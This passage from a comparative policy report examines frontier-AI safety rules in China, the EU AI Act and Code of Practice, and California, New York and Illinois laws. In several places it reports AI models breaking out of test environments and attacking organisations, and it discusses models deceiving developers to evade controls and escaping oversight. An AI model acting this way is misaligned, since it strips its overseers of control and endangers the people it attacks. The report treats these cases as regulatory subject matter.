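In their study of frontier safety policies for China, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues argue that the state already has the powers to require safety frameworks and model tests from AI developers, without a new law. Under such a framework, a developer would test a model for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance which results call for which safeguards. Chinese emergency management has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The authorities have started to extend this system to AI but have not yet worked out what prevention and warning should involve. Zhang and colleagues think safety frameworks would fill this gap, because the tests would serve as the warning and the safeguards would be ready before an emergency began.

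China could plausibly extend its filing system to cover catastrophic risk. Officials already expect a company to put thousands of questions to a chatbot before releasing it to the public, so requiring a report on whether the model can help with pathogens would extend a familiar practice. But the pass mark would have to be far stricter, and the requirement would have to cover models that a company uses only internally.

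If Zhang and colleagues are right about China's legal powers, a lack of authority cannot explain why the country has no catastrophic-risk rule for developers. The shortage of testing that Wang described might be part of the reason, and so might reluctance to slow an industry competing with America's.

Companies have done little to fill the gap themselves. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance, promising to set up safety teams and test their models. A promise to test is weaker than a safety framework, which also commits the developer to respond to what the tests find. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers, found no public framework at three of the companies it compared. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese firms that signed the Seoul pledge had published one.

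That finding now needs some qualification. In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Commercial developers have also become more cautious in practice. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported on a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. These steps may well reduce risk, but outsiders can't tell from a staged release or a new department which test result would make a company stop.

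China also has the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, though they expect it to face substantial difficulties at home. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese organization to talk to, but as an association, it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model for testing.

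### The draft export list of October 2026

China has proposed binding rules written specifically for frontier models only in export control. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one.

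荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives three tests for a restricted model. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by an account linked to the state broadcaster, gives the same three figures. China's data laws class some information as "important" and a smaller, more sensitive part as "core". Regardless of model size, the draft also restricts models trained on important data and prohibits the export of models trained on core data.

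| Technology | Licence needed | Export prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any of the three tests above, or training on "important" data | Training on "core" data |
| Agents | High performance, such as reliably completing chains of 20 subtasks | High performance, and built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Hacking tools | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | AI that generates and mutates malicious code |

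The list also covers the design of AI chips and the high-speed links between chips in large computing clusters.

According to 荣, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but is in the world's top ten. The draft would have little practical effect on most of these models because it exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so this exemption would not cover it.

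Future open models would need an export licence, but 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that they would qualify for an automatic one. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that such approvals would come almost as soon as a company applied. The spokesperson also said that foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, because the model itself stays where it is. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that installed the model on its own cloud servers overseas could get an automatic licence.

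One duty has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. They must also register exports that were already under way on that date. Each company must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the approximate price. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

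Public comment closed on 15 November. The registration duty continues until a final list takes effect, and the ministries may change the thresholds before then.

### Safety rule or trade rule

The ministry presents the list partly as a safety measure. Its spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI tools that write malicious code against critical systems, and that the tools could endanger national security and humanity if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The spokesperson also said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The aims in the commerce ministry's published answers include preventing a loss of control over technology and its improper spread. Some entries fit these safety aims well, such as the ban on exporting tools that write and mutate malicious code, which directly addresses catastrophic misuse. The licence for tools that find software flaws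 does so to a lesser extent.

The tests for models fit a concern with catastrophic risk less well. The compute threshold is the same as California's, but California requires developers of models above it to plan for catastrophic risks, while China requires them to apply to export the models. The top-ten test depends on how a model ranks against its rivals, so a model that can help someone make a nerve agent may no longer need a licence once ten better models have appeared, though it is exactly as dangerous as before. A rule that protects a technological lead would work this way, since there is little reason to guard a model that foreigners can already surpass.

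The draft's treatment of open-weight models is even harder to explain as a safety measure. It would scrutinise the sale of a closed model to one identified buyer more closely than the release of an open model to everyone, although TC260 warns in version 3.0 that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. By contrast, the exemption for apps and programming interfaces makes sense under either explanation, because the developer keeps the model and can cut off a user who abuses it.

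The list also does not apply to anything a company does inside China. A developer could release a model with dangerous abilities to the whole Chinese public without a licence from the commerce ministry. According to 玉渊谭天, the focus is the act of exporting, not the technology itself.

The list's history also suggests trade and national security motives. China has revised it repeatedly since 2001 under foreign trade law, and this revision covers solar panels as well as AI. 荣 traces the AI entries partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that built a popular agent and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for at least 2 billion dollars. The Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The draft would cover a transfer of that kind at a much earlier stage. It is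 also in tension with version 3.0, in which TC260 had complained a month earlier about countries that use export controls to hold others back.

On this evidence, the draft is mainly a trade and national security rule, with a few entries that would reduce catastrophic misuse. It could become more of a safety rule later, since the government could start refusing licences that it can now grant automatically within hours. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting open models leave the country for now while making clear that it could stop them. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the government may sort open-weight models into tiers with different controls.

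China has strong reasons not to use that power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open models win China goodwill abroad, help its start-ups attract talent and investment, and undercut the high prices of American companies. The safety benefits of any restriction would have to outweigh these advantages.

### What binds a developer

The documents differ much more in legal force than in the dangers they name.

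| Document | Legal force | Duty for a developer of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 1.0 to 3.0 | Guidance | None |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Directs government bodies | None |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance from regulators, with no penalties of their own | Expected to detect and stop improper behaviour by agents |
| CAICT's benchmark 2.0 | Voluntary test | None |
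| Scholars' draft AI laws | None | None |
| Draft export list, October 2026 | Not yet in force | A licence for restricted exports, if adopted |
| Interim export registration | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Register listed exports in advance |

China's guidance does well on the first of the four questions, which harms the texts name. TC260 covers misuse and loss of control, and its version 3.0 goes into more detail than many laws do about models that deceive their evaluators. The answers to the other three questions are weaker. Only the export measures are binding or about to be, and neither a registration nor a licence depends on a test for dangerous abilities. None of these documents requires a developer that keeps its model in China to look for such abilities before release or to report them afterwards.

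The commerce ministry enforces the export measures, and companies appear to take them seriously, judging by the early registrations. Under China's existing rules on technology trade, exporting a restricted technology without a licence can bring fines or prosecution, and these penalties would apply to the final list. The framework has no dedicated enforcer. The CAC could draw on it when reviewing a chatbot for filing, but the assessment report that the company submits need not cover weapons or loss of control.

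## The EU AI Act: a product-safety law with a chapter on systemic risk

The EU AI Act legally requires developers to look for dangerous abilities in their most capable models, which China's binding rules do not. These duties are a small part of the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021 to keep faulty or unfair AI out of products and important decisions about people. Lawmakers added the rules on frontier models near the end of the negotiations. Most regulators elsewhere were issuing ethics guidelines and other non-binding texts at the time, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

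### Risk by use

The AI Act's purpose is to improve the internal market while ensuring "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" (Article 1, reproduced in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act*, 2024). Its method comes from EU product law, under which a toymaker, for example, checks a toy against legal requirements, keeps a file of evidence and attaches the CE mark before selling it. The Act treats software in much the same way, and most of its duties depend on what the software is for.

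Article 5 bans a few practices outright, including manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, some kinds of social scoring, and reading employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

The core of the law is its rules for high-risk systems. These systems include AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and AI used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. These duties depend on how the software is used, so they would not apply if the company used the same technology to rank recipes.

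The Act also imposes lighter transparency duties. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), chatbots now have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes need labels.

General-purpose models have their own chapter because their developers can't know everything that customers will use them for. As adopted in 2024, the Act has 113 articles, of which 44 deal with high-risk systems and six with general-purpose models. A company can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, such as using AI to read its employees' emotions. The limit is 3% for a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models, for example by failing to test whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

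### From the 2021 proposal to the December deal

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use, which made sense when most systems did one job. National governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, settled their position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier. The Council's text mentioned general-purpose systems, but its main plan was to extend the high-risk rules to them, with the details to be settled later.

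The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after ChatGPT had become widely known. Parliament wanted duties for every developer of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model that others build on. Negotiators later moved towards a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper. They argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, without penalties at first. France and Germany hoped that their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with the Americans. For some weeks the dispute threatened the whole law.

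Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have to document them, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them and reduce the risks. The law would presume systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a level very few models had reached at the time. The law would keep part of the three governments' idea by letting developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties themselves would be binding and backed by fines, which the joint paper had opposed.

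The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Three of the EU's largest members had tried to make its rules on catastrophic risk voluntary, which counts against the idea that Europe regulated frontier AI simply because Europeans are cautious.

### What counts as systemic risk

Under the Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale.

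Systemic risk under the Act covers much more than catastrophe. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples from the Act's preamble: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. Discrimination can qualify even if it kills no one and causes less than a billion dollars in damage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, finds that no US state law covers as many models, dangers or kinds of harm as the European rules do.

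The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to enter the category. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which can add a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of business customers, so wide commercial use can count towards designation. The Commission can change the compute threshold as technology advances, without a new law.

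### A model crosses the threshold

Suppose a developer in Paris plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer therefore knows before training begins that the model will be above the threshold.

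Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will qualify for the systemic-risk category. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in this category.

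Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of any size. Developers must write technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so the Paris company doesn't need one. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

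Article 55 holds the main duties on catastrophic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

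These four duties fill less than a page, and the Act does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or how much risk is too much. Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal).

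### Inside the Code's safety chapter

If the Paris developer signs the Code, it must finish writing a safety framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before release. It then works through the Code's safety and security chapter.

Under the Code, a developer must first identify risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others. Chin's list of the factors for choosing them includes how fast a harm would unfold, whether it would cascade, and whether anyone could reverse it. These factors give more weight to sudden, irreversible events, so the Code is closer to a catastrophic-risk rule than the Act's definition of systemic risk is.

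The developer then analyses each risk by describing the steps by which the model could cause harm and evaluating the model. For biological weapons, it might compare how far novices get in planning an attack with and without the model's help. The testers have to draw out the model's full abilities, as a determined attacker would, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it.

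The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must have set out tiers of risk in advance, defined by measurable abilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. A tier might be "gives a biology graduate useful help at every stage of making a known pathogen". If the model reaches a tier that the developer has called unacceptable, or comes so close that the safety margin is gone, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or limit, postpone or cancel the release.

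The Code lets developers set these tiers themselves, so a company could choose lenient ones and pass its own test. The AI Office sees the full framework and can object, but the EU has not published a limit on how much help with a pathogen a model may give.

The Code also requires the developer to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched and found nobody suitable. The Act itself doesn't mandate third-party evaluations, as CSIS points out. American state legislators have found such a requirement contentious.

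Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, including test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may submit the full report up to 15 working days late if it acts in good faith and provides an interim version. The Paris company can launch without waiting for approval, though it can be held responsible for that decision later. A Chinese start-up, by contrast, in practice needs a filing number before offering the public a chatbot.

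After release, the developer keeps monitoring. The deadlines for a first incident report run from the moment when it learns that its model may have been involved:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
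| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in some other way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no leading Chinese developer.

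Refusing to sign the code of practice doesn't exempt a company from Article 55, but it removes an easy way to show compliance, and the Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Unusually, xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the ones on paperwork and copyright, so safety testing was not its main objection.

### The duties that came first

Companies had complained about the Act's cost and timetable since before it took effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The standards companies would use to show that a high-risk system complied were also behind schedule.

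The EU granted about half of that request. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Cooley, a law firm, gives the old and new dates for high-risk systems, shown here alongside the dates for general-purpose models.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
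|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Frontier duties therefore apply before the high-risk duties that the Act was first written for. A developer of a new frontier model has had to test it for weapons risks since August 2025, but a company selling software that screens job applicants has no high-risk duties until December 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers whose models were already on sale by August 2025 have to comply by August 2027, still four months before the high-risk duties begin.

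The original timetable already put general-purpose models a year ahead of high-risk systems, and the general-purpose duties had taken effect before the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Developers of high-risk systems also lacked standards, whereas frontier developers already had the Code. The delay therefore does not show that the EU now cares more about catastrophe than about discrimination. Still, legislators chose not to suspend the frontier rules, although industry had asked them to.

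The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. As in China, legislators eased the general burden on companies while tightening protection against a harm that voters readily understand.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In its first year of supervising general-purpose models, the AI Office could not compel developers to answer its questions. It relied on guidance and "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to Wilson Sonsini. Since 2 August 2026, it has had formal powers to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

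The Act already had a test case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

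By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

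The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. The AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

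On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has paid a fine. The AI Act was built around hiring software and medical devices, but its most prominent enforcement effort so far concerns AI agents that escaped their developers' control.

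Enforcement may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

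The exemption is broad, but *Article 55* requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. If that phrase has any effect, it must cover some of the work done before release. The Commission's case would be strongest for a model that the developer later sold in Europe and weakest for a prototype that never left the laboratory.

Staffing could limit the AI Office even if it keeps its powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough people to read frameworks and question weak ones, but probably too few to repeat the main tests on every new frontier model, since developers were releasing them every few weeks in late 2026.

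A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. TC260 had raised similar concerns in its framework a month earlier, but the EU panel was advising an office that could order a developer to act.

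### Too little or too much

People who fear catastrophe have reason to worry most about models that developers use only internally. The Act's exemption for these models, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* traces to two separate articles, could cover a company's strongest model for months while the model writes code and runs experiments, and it could escape or be stolen in that time. China's Interim Measures also leave out internal models. Defenders of the Act can answer this concern for models on their way to market, because Article 55 includes the word "development" and signatories to the Code assess risk from the start of a large training run. They have hardly any answer for a model that a company never intends to sell.

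Another complaint is that developers assess their own models. They choose the tiers, run most of the tests and decide whether to launch. The best reply is that when the experts drafted the Code, nobody could reliably measure how much a model adds to a bioweapons programme, and a fixed limit in law might soon have been wrong. The Commission can also overrule a careless decision by ordering a model's withdrawal, but the order would come after release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

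The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so some of the most dangerous applications fall outside it. The Commission had little choice, because EU treaties leave national security to member states.

Companies make the opposite criticism. Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since the Code requires outside evaluation and the Act does not. A developer can avoid that requirement by not signing, but it then has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough, and most developers prefer the certainty of signing. The complaint about cost is stronger for high-risk systems, where thousands of ordinary firms have to comply, than for frontier models, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP can also afford to test it. The largest American developers already had safety frameworks,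 so for them the Code mostly added deadlines and a regulator who reads the results.

A subtler criticism is that the EU may spread the small AI Office's attention across too many harms by grouping manipulation and threats to fundamental rights with nerve agents. So far, the office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic have been about containment and security, which suggests otherwise. But it has had its powers for only four months, and an election scandal could easily change its priorities.

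### The four questions

The AI Act includes all three classes of rule, though most are individual-harm rules. The labels on deepfakes and the new ban on sexual images are content controls, but the Act has nothing like China's list of forbidden political speech. Article 55 and the Code add catastrophic-risk rules, and the Code expressly covers both misuse and loss of control.

Unlike Article 55, the Code is not binding, but in practice a developer that ignored the Code would still have to do something comparable to satisfy the Commission.

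A frontier developer must notify the Commission, evaluate its model and reduce the risks before release, and then monitor the model and report incidents. China's chatbot standard sets numerical pass marks, such as 285 refusals out of 300 test questions. The EU's rules cover far graver dangers, but the developer sets most of the thresholds.

The AI Office enforces the frontier rules and has begun asking formal questions, but it has not yet penalised anyone. National authorities will enforce most of the rest, and many are not ready. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact. For now, the EU is better prepared to question a frontier laboratory than to inspect the hiring software its law was designed to regulate.

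## US state laws on frontier models

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws written specifically to prevent AI catastrophes, although the United States has no general federal law on AI and commentators often describe it as averse to regulation. China has no binding equivalent to these state laws, and the EU put its rules for frontier models in a law about products.

### The bill that failed

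California's legislators began with a much stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of these models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

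Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of either. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model.

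The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta, Google, OpenAI and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. Other opponents feared that the bill would discourage open-weight releases, because a developer can't foresee what others will do with its model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar case for regulating uses when they opposed the EU's frontier rules.

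Newsom's point about small models supports a broader law, but the law he signed a year later also covers models based on their size. Industry pressure therefore probably mattered more than Newsom suggested in his veto message.

SB 1047 is evidence against the idea that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. It would have required a shutdown switch and placed duties on computing providers, and the EU's legislators never considered either measure.

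### SB 53, clause by clause

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put that advice into law and a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Wiener also wrote SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

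The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. An earlier version set this threshold at 100 million dollars. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, to satisfy opponents, legislators raised the threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

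Few models seem to qualify. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three above the threshold in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's frontier rules apply but California's do not. These counts are uncertain because developers seldom publish their training compute.

The definition of catastrophic risk has a further condition besides the thresholds of 50 people or a billion dollars. The harm must come from a model that does one of these things:

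- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack seems to fall outside this definition, however many people it kills, because a human is overseeing the model. The EU's Code of Practice covers cyber offence whether or not a human is overseeing the model.

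A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law lets the developer decide how to do each of these. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

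When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well it follows its framework.

SB 53 goes further than China's Interim Measures or the EU AI Act on models that a company uses only internally. The developer's framework must cover the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

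Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. This must be reported even if it harms no one, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

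A spy could therefore copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer would not have to report it unless someone died or was hurt as a result. The EU's Code would require the developer to report the theft even if nobody was hurt.

Employees who manage safety risks get special protection if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Other engineers rely on California's older whistleblower laws.

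Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaching its main duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also started out stronger. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

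The amended act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the ban on risky releases and adopts California's definitions almost word for word. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York still requires more than California in some respects. Under the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The amendment also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, that can write regulations and consider further reporting duties.

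In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement identifies owners, addresses and contacts but, unlike a safety licence, requires no evidence that the model is safe. The fine for not filing is 1,000 dollars a day. New York removed the whistleblower protections that were in the original bill, and CSIS considers their removal a missed opportunity.

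Illinois added a third law, SB 315, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). LegiScan classes the bill as broadly bipartisan (*IL SB0315*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described its purpose in terms very close to the precautionary principle, saying it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

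Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers compliance, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

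| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
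| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Michigan and Massachusetts had similar bills under discussion when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026.

### A model that switches off its logs

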